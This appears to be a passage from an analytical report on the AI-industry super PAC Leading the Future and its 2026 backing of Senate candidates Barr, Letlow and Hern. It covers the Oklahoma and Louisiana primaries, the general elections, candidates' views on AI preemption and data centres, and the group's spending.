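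Hern's position on AI is even harder to establish. Fox News described him as the frontrunner, Trump's choice and a former chair of the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members. Its report did not link him to any AI bill or give his opinion of state AI laws. The announcement gave the public no AI-related reason for choosing Hern in particular. He may well have sponsored legislation or spoken on the subject elsewhere, and Leading the Future may have known his views from private conversations.

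### Few votes and no published answers

The candidates' votes in Congress don't fill these gaps. All three were in the House in May 2025, when it passed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the moratorium was one part of a large budget bill, and a Republican could have voted for the bill because of its tax cuts without having a firm view on AI. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium was a much clearer test, but none of the three was a senator at the time.

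The attempt in December 2025 was no more revealing, because members never had to vote on a defence bill that contained the moratorium. Scalise said that it would not go into the annual bill because that "wasn't the best place for this to fit", but that Republican leaders were "still looking at other places", according to Beecher Local's *Debate over AI heats up as GOP scraps moratorium* (2025).

Evidence like Scalise's remarks is missing for the three Senate candidates. Obernolte's record is even stronger. He co-chaired the House's bipartisan task force on AI, and PolitiFact reported his warning that letting many states write their own AI rules was "the fastest way to secure Chinese dominance of AI", which is close to Leading the Future's own argument. If the group had wanted only candidates who had argued publicly for preemption, Scalise and Obernolte would have been obvious choices, and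 Barr's energy bills would not have qualified him.

A questionnaire could have clarified the three candidates' positions on AI. In February, Public First Action announced one for candidates for Congress, governor and state attorney general, with questions on transparency, children's safety, jobs, national security, whistleblowers and the balance between federal and state authority over AI. If Leading the Future put similar questions to Barr, Letlow and Hern, neither the group nor the candidates are known to have published the answers, so voters could not check what, if anything, the three had told the group about preemption.

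### Allies on AI policy or likely winners

Leading the Future may have chosen Barr, Letlow and Hern because they agreed with it on AI, or because they were probably going to be senators anyway. Its money could change how the Senate votes if it helps a committed ally win, but would mostly buy goodwill from a candidate who was certain to win without it.

There is good evidence that AI policy guided some of the group's choices. The group did not require Trump's approval, since in May it also endorsed the Democrats Hoyle, Menendez and Torres. They wanted AI regulated for reasons that, according to Axios, included privacy, security, jobs and the environment. That position is compatible with a national framework, but it hardly suggests that they were close allies of the industry. All three were also sitting House members, so endorsing them carried little risk.

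The group also sometimes backed candidates before Trump did. *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* (Pack and Steinhauser, 2026) reported on 6 April that the group was pledging $1.5 million for three Republicans in House primaries. Trump had already endorsed Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa, but according to Fox News he had not yet taken a side in the Georgia district where Jim Kingston was running. Kingston later won the primary. The group may also have backed Barr before Trump did, if American Mission's first payment for him came in April.

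The campaign against Bores, who wrote a state AI safety law, is the clearest case of spending motivated by policy. Bot Mutiny, summarising Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, put the two AI networks' spending for and against Bores at $21.3 million, or 42% of their primary spending. But this is evidence about whom Leading the Future opposed, and the group could have chosen the candidates it backed for their chances of winning.

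The evidence for the likely-winner explanation is stronger in the three Senate races. Trump had endorsed Barr three weeks before the list came out and was already backing Letlow by then, according to WTOP's report on the Barr endorsement. He also backed Hern and Alme, so all four Senate candidates promised money in May had his support. Barr was already the nominee, and Letlow and Hern were the frontrunners in their races.

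According to a count published after the June primaries by the office of Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries. Two had not yet faced voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman from Illinois, had lost.

The group probably won so often because it mostly supported candidates who were already ahead. The same is probably true of Public First Action, which wanted different AI laws and had done almost as well. It had backed candidates in 11 races, and every one except Bores had won. Opposing groups with different messages are unlikely both to have had advertisements persuasive enough to explain these results.

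Both sides also largely avoided close races in November. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. That figure combines Leading the Future with its opponents and counts primary spending in the total, so it doesn't measure how the group chose any one candidate, but it is consistent with a preference for places where the nominee was almost sure to win.

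The two explanations overlap because Trump wanted a single federal AI framework. A Republican senator who owed the nomination partly to Trump would probably vote for one if Trump asked, whatever they had said about AI before. In his endorsement, quoted in the Barr Senate campaign's *President Donald Trump Endorses Andy Barr for U.S. Senate* (2026), Trump called Barr "always a Vote we can count on". Leading the Future may have treated Trump's approval as a rough sign of how a candidate would vote, which would explain why it did not insist on a long AI record.

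It would be an unreliable sign, though, because a candidate can be loyal to Trump on most things and still object to Congress overriding their own state's laws. Republicans helped defeat the moratorium in 2025, and when the attempt to put it in the defence bill failed, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri welcomed the news and called the moratorium "a terrible provision".

On the public evidence, the group probably looked first for Republicans likely to win and then checked that they were friendly enough to the industry. Barr's bills gave it a real reason to back him, even though they would not change state AI laws. Letlow's support for the Meta site was a weaker reason to back her, and the only reasons on record for backing Hern are his lead and Trump's endorsement.

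## The June contests in Oklahoma and Louisiana

Hern won the Republican nomination in Oklahoma on 16 June 2026 with 69.8% of the vote, and Letlow won hers in Louisiana eleven days later with 56.9%. Trump had endorsed both of them months before Leading the Future did. Hern had no serious rival from early April, but Letlow had to defeat a sitting senator and then John Fleming, a former official in Trump's first administration who was level with her in the June polls.

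### How the Oklahoma seat came open

On 5 March Trump announced that Mullin would replace Kristi Noem as Secretary of Homeland Security. Trump had removed Noem after scrutiny of the department's immigration enforcement, according to CBS News' *Alan Armstrong tapped by Oklahoma governor to fill Markwayne Mullin's Senate seat*. The Senate confirmed Mullin on 23 March by 54 votes to 45. His seat was already due for election in November, and Trump had endorsed him for another term.

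Governor Kevin Stitt had 30 days to appoint a temporary senator. Oklahoma had no clear procedure for this until 2021, according to House Speaker Kyle Hilbert's statement on the appointment. A law passed that year requires the appointee to have belonged to the previous senator's party for at least five years and to sign a public oath not to run for the seat when it next appears on the ballot. It was unclear whether a court would enforce the oath, but the question never arose.

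The oath made the appointment unattractive to anyone who wanted to stay in the Senate. Inside Elections' *Oklahoma Senate* described a House member as an unlikely choice for that reason, and because Speaker Mike Johnson would have lost a Republican vote until a special election filled the House seat. On 24 March Stitt chose Alan Armstrong, the executive chairman of Williams Companies, a Tulsa natural gas pipeline operator. Armstrong took office that afternoon. Hern therefore stayed in the House during his campaign and never had to run against an incumbent.

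### The length of the term

Fox News mistakenly reported in May that the Oklahoma candidates were competing for "the final two years" of Mullin's term. The term began in January 2021, after Jim Inhofe won the seat in the 2020 election. Inhofe retired early, and Mullin won a special election in 2022 for the remaining four years. Those ended in January 2027, so Mullin left only about nine months unserved.

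The website of the Office of U.S. Senator Alan Armstrong described him as "Serving Through January 2027". State law, as reproduced in Justia's *2022 Oklahoma Statutes* (2022), lets an appointee serve only "until a successor is elected", which left the exact date of Armstrong's departure unclear. Stitt had said that Armstrong would stay until 3 January. But five days before the November election, the state's attorney general, Gentner Drummond, wrote in a formal opinion that the winner would take over as soon as the state certified the results, as Ramos (2026) reported in *Oklahoma AG says Senate seat will be filled by election winner*.

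Hern therefore won both the last few weeks of the old term and a new six-year term that runs until January 2033. According to *Kevin Hern sworn in early as Oklahoma's newest senator* (Hubbard, 2026), he took the oath on 30 November, which gave him seniority over the other new senators due to start in January. The time in office he won with Leading the Future's backing was about three times as long as the Fox News report implied.

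### Hern's primary

Hern announced his candidacy on 11 March, before the Senate had confirmed Mullin. His strongest potential Republican rivals were Stitt and Stephanie Bice, another House member from Oklahoma. In a poll taken for the Club for Growth from 7 to 9 March, Hern led Stitt by 52% to 40% and Bice by 49% to 37%. The Club's PAC endorsed Hern, so its poll may have overstated his lead.

Trump gave Hern his "complete and total endorsement", according to News From The States, and local television reported it on 14 March. The Oklahoma Constitution, a political newspaper in the state, wrote that the endorsement made Hern the frontrunner and probably deterred other major candidates. This is hard to confirm for the two strongest rivals, Stitt and Bice, because news outlets had reported on 13 March that neither would run. They may have known the endorsement was coming, or Hern's lead in the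 poll may have been enough to deter them. The endorsement could still have discouraged others, since candidates had until 3 April to file.

Senior Republicans endorsed Hern soon afterwards. Senate majority leader John Thune did so on 19 March, as did Tim Scott of South Carolina and James Lankford, Oklahoma's other senator. By the end of the month Hern's campaign had raised $8.3 million and spent less than $70,000 of it. His four opponents were Ty England, a country singer; William Sean Buckner, an Air Force veteran; Brian Ragain, a retired firefighter; and Nick Hankins, a business intelligence developer who had run for the House in 2024.

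A poll by JMC Analytics, a Republican firm, on 2 and 3 June put Hern at 41% and England second at 8%, with 44% undecided. Oklahoma holds a runoff only if nobody wins a majority. Hern needed about one in five of the undecided voters to reach 50%, while England would have needed nearly all of them. Hern's main risk was having to campaign until a runoff on 25 August.

Hern won 267,222 votes to England's 51,875 (13.5%), and the other three candidates shared 16.7%. The Washington Examiner's *GOP's Kevin Hern wins Oklahoma Senate primary to replace Mullin* described him as having been "heavily favored" and as almost certain to win the general election. Oklahoma last elected a Democrat to the Senate in 1990.

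### Louisiana's new rules and Cassidy's defeat

Louisiana had changed how it chose nominees since Bill Cassidy's last election. In most of the state's congressional elections since 1978, candidates of all parties had run on one ballot open to all voters. If nobody won a majority, the top two advanced to a runoff, even if they belonged to the same party. A Republican senator could therefore offset losses among Republicans by winning over Democrats.

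In January 2024 Louisiana Governor Jeff Landry signed a law that brought back separate party primaries for Congress, starting in 2026. Voters registered with a party can vote only in that party's primary, while unaffiliated voters can vote in either. A candidate still needs a majority to win, and if nobody gets one, the top two meet in a runoff. The 2026 contest was the state's first Senate election under party primaries since 2010. Cassidy criticised the law the month Landry signed it.

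Cassidy had good reason to dislike the new election rules. In 2020 he won 59% of the vote in the first round under the old rules. Three months later he was one of seven Republican senators who voted to convict Trump in his impeachment trial over the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The state party censured him, and he later spoke out against Trump's 2024 candidacy. When Cassidy sought a third term, Trump urged Louisianans to vote against him.

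Trump endorsed Letlow as a challenger on 18 January 2026, two days before she entered the race. She had been in the House since 2021, when she won a special election for the seat her husband, Luke, had won. He had died of complications from COVID-19 shortly before he was due to take office. *Republican Julia Letlow and Democrat Jamie Davis advance* (Palermo, 2026) quotes Robert Hogan, a political scientist at Louisiana State University, as saying that Trump's role was "pivotal for her to even get in the race". Because the endorsement came before her campaign began, no poll can show how well she would have done without it.

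Two other challengers left the race and endorsed Letlow. Blake Miguez, a state senator, withdrew on 3 February to run for her House seat, and Eric Skrmetta, a member of the commission that regulates the state's utilities, withdrew ten days later. Landry also endorsed Letlow. Fleming, a physician who had served in the House from 2009 to 2017 before joining Trump's first administration, stayed in the race.

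Cassidy had the support of Republican Senate leaders, including Thune, and of the party's Senate campaign committee, but Trump opposed him and he came third in Louisiana. Trump and Thune both backed Hern in Oklahoma, so it is hard to tell from his victory whose support mattered more.

Cassidy also had far more money than Letlow. By 26 April his campaign had spent $9.4 million and Fleming's $9.9 million, while Letlow's had spent $2.8 million. These figures leave out spending by outside groups, which may have narrowed the gap. Letlow still finished well ahead of both opponents, which would be hard to explain without Trump's endorsement.

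| Candidate | First round, 16 May | Runoff, 27 June | Change in votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julia Letlow | 179,903 (44.8%) | 180,002 (56.9%) | +99 |
| John Fleming | 113,437 (28.3%) | 136,591 (43.1%) | +23,154 |
| Bill Cassidy | 99,496 (24.8%) | Eliminated | −99,496 |
| Mark Spencer | 8,338 (2.1%) | Eliminated | −8,338 |
| Total | 401,174 | 316,593 | −84,581 |

Letlow did much better than in the polls. An average of polls from early May had her at 33%, Fleming at 27% and Cassidy at 22%, with 18% undecided or for others. In the vote, she beat that average by more than 11 points, Fleming by less than 2 and Cassidy by 3. Most late deciders seem to have chosen the candidate Trump had endorsed, as they had in Kentucky.

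The new rules hurt Cassidy, but they probably did not cause his defeat on their own. He finished 13,941 votes behind Fleming, and 344,838 people voted in the Democratic primary on the same day. If about 4% of them had been able to vote for Cassidy instead, he would have reached the runoff. But he would then have had to beat Letlow, and he trailed her by 23 and 40 points in two polls of Republican primary voters in late April and early May. He had led her narrowly in a March poll by Public Opinion Strategies, but his position had become much worse by the time people voted.

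The old all-party system would have given Cassidy a better chance, but he could still have lost. A Democrat would probably have taken one of the two places in the second round, leaving Cassidy and Letlow to compete for the other. He trailed her by about 80,000 votes in May. To close that gap, he would have needed the votes of nearly a quarter of the people who voted in the Democratic primary, who would also have had Democratic candidates to choose from. This is only a rough guide, because an all-party vote would have taken place in November with a much larger electorate. But it suggests that losing so many Republicans was a bigger problem for Cassidy than losing access to Democratic voters.

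### The runoff between Letlow and Fleming

Letlow fell about 20,700 votes short of a majority on 16 May, so she and Fleming went to a runoff six weeks later. Cassidy, the candidate Trump most wanted to beat, had already been eliminated. ABC News' *Trump-endorsed Louisiana Rep. Letlow defeats Fleming in competitive GOP Senate runoff* (2026) described the two remaining candidates as conservatives who campaigned on their loyalty to the president.

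Letlow campaigned largely on Trump's endorsement. Trump did not travel to Louisiana, but he repeated his support on social media when early voting began and held a telephone rally for her on 25 June, two days before the vote. Most of the state's Republican establishment also backed her, including Scalise and more than 50 state legislators, as did five senators from other states.

Fleming campaigned as an ally of Trump despite not having his endorsement. He pointed to his service in the first Trump administration and told ABC News that the two men "enjoy a warm relationship". His best-known supporters from outside Louisiana were the conservative House members Paul Gosar, Scott Perry and Marlin Stutzman.

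The advertising turned hostile, and much of it was about immigration. Fleming, who was campaigning for stronger borders, complained of "dark money" and a series of attack advertisements that portrayed him as weak on illegal immigration. Barr had faced a similar attack in Kentucky. The outside groups on Letlow's side included the Accountability Project PAC, which also paid for a poll, and Leading the Future, which had pledged $2 million for three states, with her share unspecified. The campaigns themselves had little money left. In late April Letlow's had $1.6 million and Fleming's had $1.4 million, and both still had to pay for the last weeks of the first round. Outside money could therefore make up a larger part of the advertising in the runoff than before.

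The polls became closer as the vote approached.

| Poll | Letlow | Fleming | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harper Polling, 18 to 19 May | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| JMC Analytics, 18 to 19 May | 45% | 44% | 11% |
| Kaplan Strategies, 24 to 26 May | 52% | 37% | 10% |
| BDPC, 15 to 16 June | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| JMC Analytics, 21 to 22 June | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| Quantus Insights, 23 to 24 June | 48% | 45% | 7% |

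Campaigns and their supporters paid for several of the Louisiana polls, so any single poll deserves caution. The most direct comparison is between the two JMC polls, in which Letlow fell from 1 point ahead to 5 points behind in a month. The three June polls average to an exact tie.

Letlow then won by almost 14 points. Either most undecided voters chose her in the last days or the June polls had underestimated her. Trump's telephone rally, held after the last poll, may have helped, as may late advertising or better organisation on election day. Hogan told ABC News that Letlow had been in the stronger position from the start, which fits the result better than the June polls do.

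Letlow's share rose from 45% in May to 57% in the runoff mainly because fewer people voted. Turnout fell by 21% to about 317,000, while Letlow won just 99 more votes than in the first round. Fleming gained about 23,000 votes, equal to only about a fifth of what Cassidy and Spencer had won between them in May.

Lionel Rainey, a Republican strategist, had expected turnout to drop. He told ABC News that some people had voted in the first round "just to vote against Cassidy" and now had less reason to return. But Letlow and Fleming, who had won nearly all of the vote against Cassidy, both gained votes, which would be unlikely if those people had been the main group to stay at home. The simpler explanation is that most of Cassidy's supporters stayed at home and Fleming won over a minority of them. The totals cannot prove this, because they do not show how individuals voted. Some of Letlow's first-round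 voters may have stayed at home and been replaced by former Cassidy supporters.

### How open the contests were when Leading the Future stepped in

Letlow and Hern were both frontrunners when Leading the Future endorsed them on 22 May, but they were not equally safe.

| | Oklahoma | Louisiana |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's endorsement | By 14 March | 18 January |
| Strongest opponent on 22 May | Ty England, country singer | John Fleming, state treasurer |
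| Poll nearest to 22 May | Hern ahead by 33 points | Letlow ahead by 1, 15 or 17 points |
| Winner's margin | 56 points | 14 points |

In Oklahoma the outcome was hardly in doubt. Filing had closed seven weeks earlier with no major opponent in the race, and Hern had more than $8 million in the bank at the end of March. An equal share of the $2 million pledge would have added about 8% to that balance and about 40% to Letlow's late April balance. Louisiana was the better place to spend if the group wanted to change who won.

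The first-round result gave Letlow a large advantage. If the same people had voted again, she would have needed only 19% of those who had supported Cassidy or Spencer to reach a majority, while Fleming would have needed 81%. But nobody could be sure in May who would vote again in late June, and Fleming could have won if turnout had fallen mainly among Letlow's voters. A JMC poll within days of the first round showed the two almost level.

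Backing Letlow therefore carried a risk that backing Hern did not. If Fleming had won, Leading the Future would have spent money against a likely senator whose vote it might later have needed on a national framework. This makes Louisiana a partial exception to the group's preference for safe winners.

Leading the Future took more of a risk on Letlow than on Hern, but it announced its support only after the most dangerous part of her campaign was over. Backing her while Cassidy was still in the race would have meant openly opposing a sitting senator whom the Republican leadership supported. By 22 May Cassidy was out, and Letlow had Trump's endorsement and had finished almost 17 points ahead of Fleming in the voting.

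## The general elections of 3 November 2026

Barr, Letlow and Hern all won on 3 November. Letlow beat the Democrat Jamie Davis by only about 51% to 49% in Louisiana, which Trump had carried by 22 points two years earlier. Neither she nor Davis made AI a main theme. In Louisiana and Kentucky, arguments about AI were mostly about data centres and who should pay for their electricity, although Barr and his Democratic opponent also disagreed openly about preemption.

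### The three results and the 2024 vote

In Kentucky, Barr defeated Charles Booker, who had lost the state's 2022 Senate race to Rand Paul, and Christopher Campbell of the Kentucky Party, according to LINK nky's *Andy Barr wins U.S. Senate seat* (2026). In Oklahoma, Hern defeated N'Kiyla Jasmine Thomas, a nurse and member of the Chickasaw Nation. KTOK's *Democratic Socialist Wins Oklahoma Senate Primary* (2026) reported that Thomas had beaten Jim Priest in the Democratic runoff in late August. That left her ten weeks to campaign for the general election. Tomlinson's *Hern takes Senate race in Oklahoma as Tedford wins House seat* (2026) reported that Hern had been the nominee since June and raised far more money.

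The next morning, *Closer than you think* (Gallinaro, 2026) reported that Letlow led the count in Louisiana by fewer than 26,000 out of 1.46 million votes. Her lead of about 1.8 percentage points was about 20 points smaller than Trump's winning margin there in 2024. Letlow would have lost if about 13,000 of her voters had chosen Davis instead.

Trump had won Kentucky, where Barr was running, by about 31 points and Oklahoma, where Hern was running, by about 34, both wider margins than in Louisiana. A shift as large as Louisiana's would still have left Barr ahead by about 10 points and Hern by about 14. Comparisons with a presidential year need some caution because fewer people vote in midterms, and part of any shift comes from who stays at home.

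Democrats took both houses of Congress. *Oklahoma Election Results* (Siatkowski, Viriyapah and colleagues, 2026) described Oklahoma's Republicans as keeping their hold on the state despite a "national blue wave". *Gallrein and Barr hold the line for Republicans* (MacDonald, 2026) gave a similar account of northern Kentucky.

### How the Louisiana race tightened

Davis, a farmer in Tensas Parish (population 4,400), had served on its police jury, the local governing body. He was the first Black Democrat to win the party's nomination for the Senate in Louisiana and would have been the first Black senator from the state to take a seat. The legislature elected P.B.S. Pinchback in 1873, but the Senate refused to admit him. Cherry (2026), in *Jamie Davis trims Julia Letlow's lead in Senate race*, recalled this history and noted that local media had called Davis a "long shot".

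Even in the summer, the published polls gave little support for the double-digit Letlow win that many people had expected. The table shows the three polls in *GOP grows anxious over Jamie Davis in Louisiana Senate race* (Cherry, 2026) alongside the result.

| | August poll | Second poll | October poll | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julia Letlow | 41% | 48% | 47% | 51% |
| Jamie Davis | 37% | 44% | 47% | 49% |
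| Letlow's lead | 4 points | 4 points | Tied | About 2 points |
| Undecided or other | 22% | 8% | 6% | |

Letlow led by only 4 points in August. People who thought the seat was safe presumably assumed that most of the undecided 22% were Republicans who would come back to her. By the second poll each candidate had gained 7 points, so the undecided voters had split evenly. Davis then drew level in October.

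The early vote was the next warning sign for Letlow. Registered Democrats made up 42% of early voters and Republicans 39%, and 34.4% of early voters were Black. John Couvillon, a Louisiana pollster, estimated that 10% to 20% of the Republicans who voted early had chosen Davis. About 500,000 people had voted by then, so his estimate implies 20,000 to 39,000 Republican votes for Davis before election day. Letlow's final lead was about the same size.

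Letlow's allies reacted late. Outside groups spent $1.75 million supporting her in October, nearly three-quarters of it between the 26th and the 31st. Most of the late money came from the Accountability Project, the super PAC tied to Governor Jeff Landry that had also helped her in the runoff. Trump held another telephone rally. Couvillon thought the Letlow campaign had been "caught flatfooted", and asked why else her side would start attacking Davis after half a million people had voted.

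The late effort may have helped Letlow. She finished 4 points higher than in the October poll and Davis finished 2 points higher, so Letlow seems to have won most of the last undecided voters. But differences this small are well within the error of an ordinary poll, and some of those voters were probably Republicans who would have returned to her without any advertising.

### Why Louisiana was so close

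Robert Hogan, the Louisiana State University political scientist, told Gallinaro that voters were worried about the economy and that Trump's approval rating was lower than Republicans would have liked. He said some people may therefore have begun to question their support for the party. WBRZ's *Louisiana Republican Julia Letlow wins U.S. Senate race* (2026) listed high fuel prices, inflation and an unpopular war in Iran as national problems for Republicans.

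Letlow had campaigned on Trump's endorsement in June and won the nomination largely because of it, so she could not easily distance herself from him in October to escape a backlash. Palermo wrote in *Letlow wins Louisiana Senate Race, but Davis makes it close* (2026) that Davis's grassroots campaign gained momentum as Trump's approval fell. Diane Schnell, a former Republican who was training Davis's volunteers in the New Orleans suburb of Kenner, told Cherry that she knew Hispanic Republicans who were voting for Davis because of Trump.

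Hogan also gave Davis some of the credit, saying he probably had a future in the party and perhaps in statewide office. Davis's strength as a candidate is hard to separate from a good year for the party, but he rose in the polls with little of the money that usually buys name recognition. His campaign reported an average donation of $18 and took no money from corporate PACs, and Hogan pointed to the lack of financial support from the national Democratic Party.

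The national party had reasons to spend its money elsewhere. In mid-October, Inside Elections still rated the Republican-held seats in Maine, Ohio and Texas as toss-ups. Davis trailed in a poll of a state Trump had won by 22 points, so his race would not have looked like a better investment. The final margin was under 2 points, and a few million dollars might have elected him. But Republican groups would have seen a large Democratic investment and could have responded in September instead of the last week of October.

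Louisiana Republicans had also just been through a divisive primary. Nearly 100,000 people voted for Cassidy in May, and most of them seem to have stayed home for the runoff. If a quarter of them then voted for Davis, they would account for roughly as many Republican defections as Couvillon saw in the early vote. There is no direct evidence that they did, but they were the Republicans with the most obvious reason not to vote for Letlow.

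The national mood was probably the largest factor, since it would have hurt a Republican in any state. Davis's appeal, Cassidy's defeat and the Letlow campaign's slow response were more local, and in a race this close any of them could have accounted for the last few points. Neither Gallinaro nor Palermo mentions AI in explaining the result.

### What Letlow and Davis said about data centres

Davis ran mainly on the cost of living. His campaign website, Jamie Davis for U.S. Senate, opened with electricity rates, insurance and health care. He cited 33 rural hospitals at risk of closing and an average home insurance bill of $7,304 a year, the third highest in the country. *A Black Farmer Is Running to Become Louisiana's Next U.S. Senator* (Wright, 2026) reported that he also promised to lower diesel prices for farmers.

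The Accountability Project answered with a $400,000 advertisement in the last week of October. It showed an AI-generated image of Davis walking slowly towards the camera while captions accused him of supporting, among other things, abortion on demand, weaker criminal sentences and citizenship for illegal immigrants. Cherry called the claims "wildly exaggerated". The image was the most conspicuous appearance of AI in the race, but none of the captions mentioned AI policy or data centres.

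There was plenty to argue about over data centres in Louisiana. Meta's Hyperion site, in Letlow's House district, is in the same corner of the state as Tensas Parish. According to Straight Arrow News' *Meta fights order to disclose job, power figures*, the company expected the site to grow from 2 gigawatts to 5 by 2032, and it was resisting an order to disclose how many jobs the site would create and how much power it would use.

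Electricity bills were the main worry. In May the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a consumer group that opposes the local utility's plans for new gas plants, published a report with the Sierra Club on five very large projects in the state, including Hyperion and three Amazon sites. The group's summary, *As Larger AI Data Centers Race into Louisiana* (2026), warned that households and existing businesses could pay billions of dollars for power lines and gas plants. Both organisations were campaigning against the projects' terms, so the warning is closer to a worst case than to a neutral forecast.

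Floodlight reported in *Louisiana senator helped secure Meta's largest data center* that Jay Morris, a Republican state senator, had lobbied a utility regulator for the data center, co-sponsored two bills that made its land deal possible, and later sold land beside the site.

In April, before the first round of the primaries, Davis called on his website for utility regulators to make developers pay the full cost of the energy that data centres need, according to OnTheIssues' *Jamie Davis on Technology*. He later said he also opposed "secret NDAs" (non-disclosure agreements) in development deals and "land grabs" for industry. He gave carbon pipelines as his example of farmland being taken, though both phrases would also fit complaints about data centres.

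Letlow's position on utility bills was similar to Davis's, but she relied on Meta's promise to cover its own energy and water costs, whereas Davis wanted regulators to make developers pay. A household worried about its electricity bill might reasonably care about that difference, but it is a narrow basis for a campaign against a project that promised thousands of construction jobs.

Davis's use of one of Letlow's votes suggests that data centres were a secondary issue for him. In July 2025 she voted for Trump's large tax and spending bill, and Davis's website cited the vote as evidence that she had cut health care. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, a Democrat, attacked his own opponent for supporting the same bill because it contained tax breaks that, Ossoff said, data centre companies were using.

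On election night Davis said he would keep fighting for safe drinking water, clean air, good schools and health care. Louisiana's voters had heard about data centres and their effect on bills, but there is little sign that these issues decided the Senate race. Regulation of AI models themselves, Leading the Future's main concern, was even less prominent in the campaign.

### Preemption, coal and electricity bills in Kentucky

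AI policy was easier to find in Kentucky, partly because the *Lexington Herald-Leader* asked the main Senate candidates of both parties about it in March 2026. Horn reported in *Kentucky's Senate candidates divided on how to handle artificial intelligence* that Barr, Cameron and Morris all supported preemption and said they fully backed Trump on it.

Barr was the most enthusiastic of the three. He argued that AI is a matter of interstate commerce, which Congress has the power to regulate, and that a single national system would help the United States stay ahead of China. Asked about jobs, he called himself a "free market guy" and said he would hesitate to have the government intervene. He compared AI to the car and the internet, disruptive technologies whose benefits could outweigh their drawbacks in the long run. This interview is much better evidence than his bills that he agreed with Leading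 the Future on its main goal, because the bills dealt with power supply and did not address state AI laws.

Barr's position on preemption does not explain why Leading the Future preferred him to his rivals. Cameron gave much the same answer, saying that Washington should set the rules rather than California, and Morris supported Trump's position too. Republican voters who cared about preemption therefore had no reason to choose one of the three leading candidates over another. The only Republican in Horn's article who opposed preemption was Michael Faris, a minor candidate who did not want to override "states rights" and thought the country was already well ahead of China.

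In the general election, Kentucky voters did have a choice on preemption. Booker told the *Herald-Leader* that he understood its supporters' concerns but opposed it. He also wanted a moratorium on new data centres "while we wrap our arms around this revolution", and said Kentuckians should own a stake in the industry and receive dividends. He thought AI's possible effect on employment strengthened the case for a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone.

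Of the other four Democratic candidates with well-funded campaigns, only Pamela Stevenson, a leader in the state House, opposed preemption as firmly as he did. Logan Forsythe, a Lexington lawyer, could accept it under a different president but did not trust the Trump administration to write the rules. Amy McGrath wanted to study Trump's order first. Romans did not reject preemption outright and mildly supported a data centre planned near his home.

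Barr also raised AI unprompted, as an argument for coal. Barr for Senate's *Andy Barr Unveils Plan to Revive Kentucky Coal Jobs* presented AI's growing demand for power as a chance to bring back mining jobs. He announced the plan in Lynch, an old coal town. According to KET's *Barr Campaigns on Coal in Eastern Kentucky*, his message was that coal should fuel the AI boom. He told the *Herald-Leader* that he had discussed the idea with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

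Other Kentucky politicians were more worried about electricity bills. The state House voted 90 to 8 for a bill to stop the cost of powering data centres from falling on other customers, but it stalled in the state Senate. Supporters added its text to another bill, but a House committee removed it on 15 April, the last day of the session, according to WVXU (2026). In July, Morgan McGarvey, Louisville's Democratic congressman, objected to a 400-megawatt data centre in the city and demanded that local families not pay for it. The Office of Congressman Morgan McGarvey (2026) said the first phase was due to open in October, weeks before the election.

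Every candidate the *Herald-Leader* interviewed, including Barr, expressed support for communities that did not want a data centre. Barr's position is in tension with his bill to speed up federal approval of large projects. The advertising in the Republican primary was about immigration and loyalty to Trump, and it is unclear how hard Booker pressed the issue of data centres in the autumn. Kentucky's candidates had real differences over AI, but there is no good evidence that those differences decided many votes.

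### Oklahoma

Much less is known about the role of AI in the Oklahoma race. KTOK's report on the August runoff gave health care reform and civil rights as Thomas's main themes, and described Hern in terms of his funds and Trump's endorsement. This suggests that neither candidate was introduced to voters through the issue of AI, but the report was short and written ten weeks before the election, so data centres may still have come up.

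### Attacks over AI-industry money

In other states, Democrats attacked their opponents over data centres and technology money. Roll Call's *Data center anxiety plays out in Senate campaign debates* (2026) reported that candidates of both parties were attacking each other over donations from Big Tech groups. In Texas, James Talarico claimed in an advertisement that data centres had "bankrolled" his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton. Public opinion of data centres had worsened, which favoured such attacks. In a Pew survey in July and August, 50% of adults thought data centres were mostly bad for home energy costs, up from 38% in January.

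The nearest equivalent in Kentucky came from Faris, who said his Republican rivals supported preemption because "it's what their wealthy donors want" and called it "pay to play politics". He said this about all three leading candidates, before American Mission had reported any spending for Barr. In the Democratic primary for Barr's old House seat, Petrey, a candidate who had worked in the data centre business, asked candidates at every level to refuse donations from data centre developers and support a moratorium, according to WKMS's *A data center insider wants to halt their construction in Kentucky* (2026). The request was not aimed at Barr in particular.

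On his website, Davis accused Letlow of taking "millions" in donations from Washington PACs, but the evidence he cited was $1 million from a Trump-aligned super PAC and Landry's help in funding another. He did not use Leading the Future as an example there. It is unclear whether Booker or Thomas ever criticised their opponents for the group's support.

Such an attack would have been harder to make in these states than in Texas or Ohio. Dan Cassino, a political scientist at Fairleigh Dickinson University, told Roll Call that members of Congress may be less exposed on data centres than state and local politicians, because they "weren't on zoning boards". Barr, Letlow and Hern were all members of the House. The group also spent money to reach voters under the name American Mission, which does not suggest a connection to AI.

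## What Leading the Future spent in the three races and what difference it could have made

American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, spent between $1.8 million and $2.3 million supporting Barr, Letlow and Hern, about 5% or 6% of what the network spent on candidates in the 2026 elections. The money is very unlikely to have decided Barr's or Hern's nomination. It was probably also too small to decide the June runoff or the November election in Louisiana, though it had a better chance of mattering there because polls before the runoff were tied on average and Letlow won in November by less than 2 points.

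### The reported sums

The table gives the latest figures for each race, which run to 9 July for Barr, to 8 October for Hern, and past the election for Letlow.

| | Barr, Kentucky | Letlow, Louisiana | Hern, Oklahoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledged | $750,000 | Part of $2m | Part of $2m |
| American Mission, nomination | $676,368 | $667,187 | $220,617 |
| American Mission, general election | None by 9 July | Between $0 and $506,197 | $252,901 |
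| Dates | Reported by 11 May | Mid-June to 25 June, then after the runoff | Early June, then 2 July |
| Share of all outside spending | Under 2% | Unknown | At most about 20% |
| Rival AI groups | None by 9 July | None | $808,341 |
| Cryptocurrency groups | $7.8m | At least $350,000 | $1.04m |

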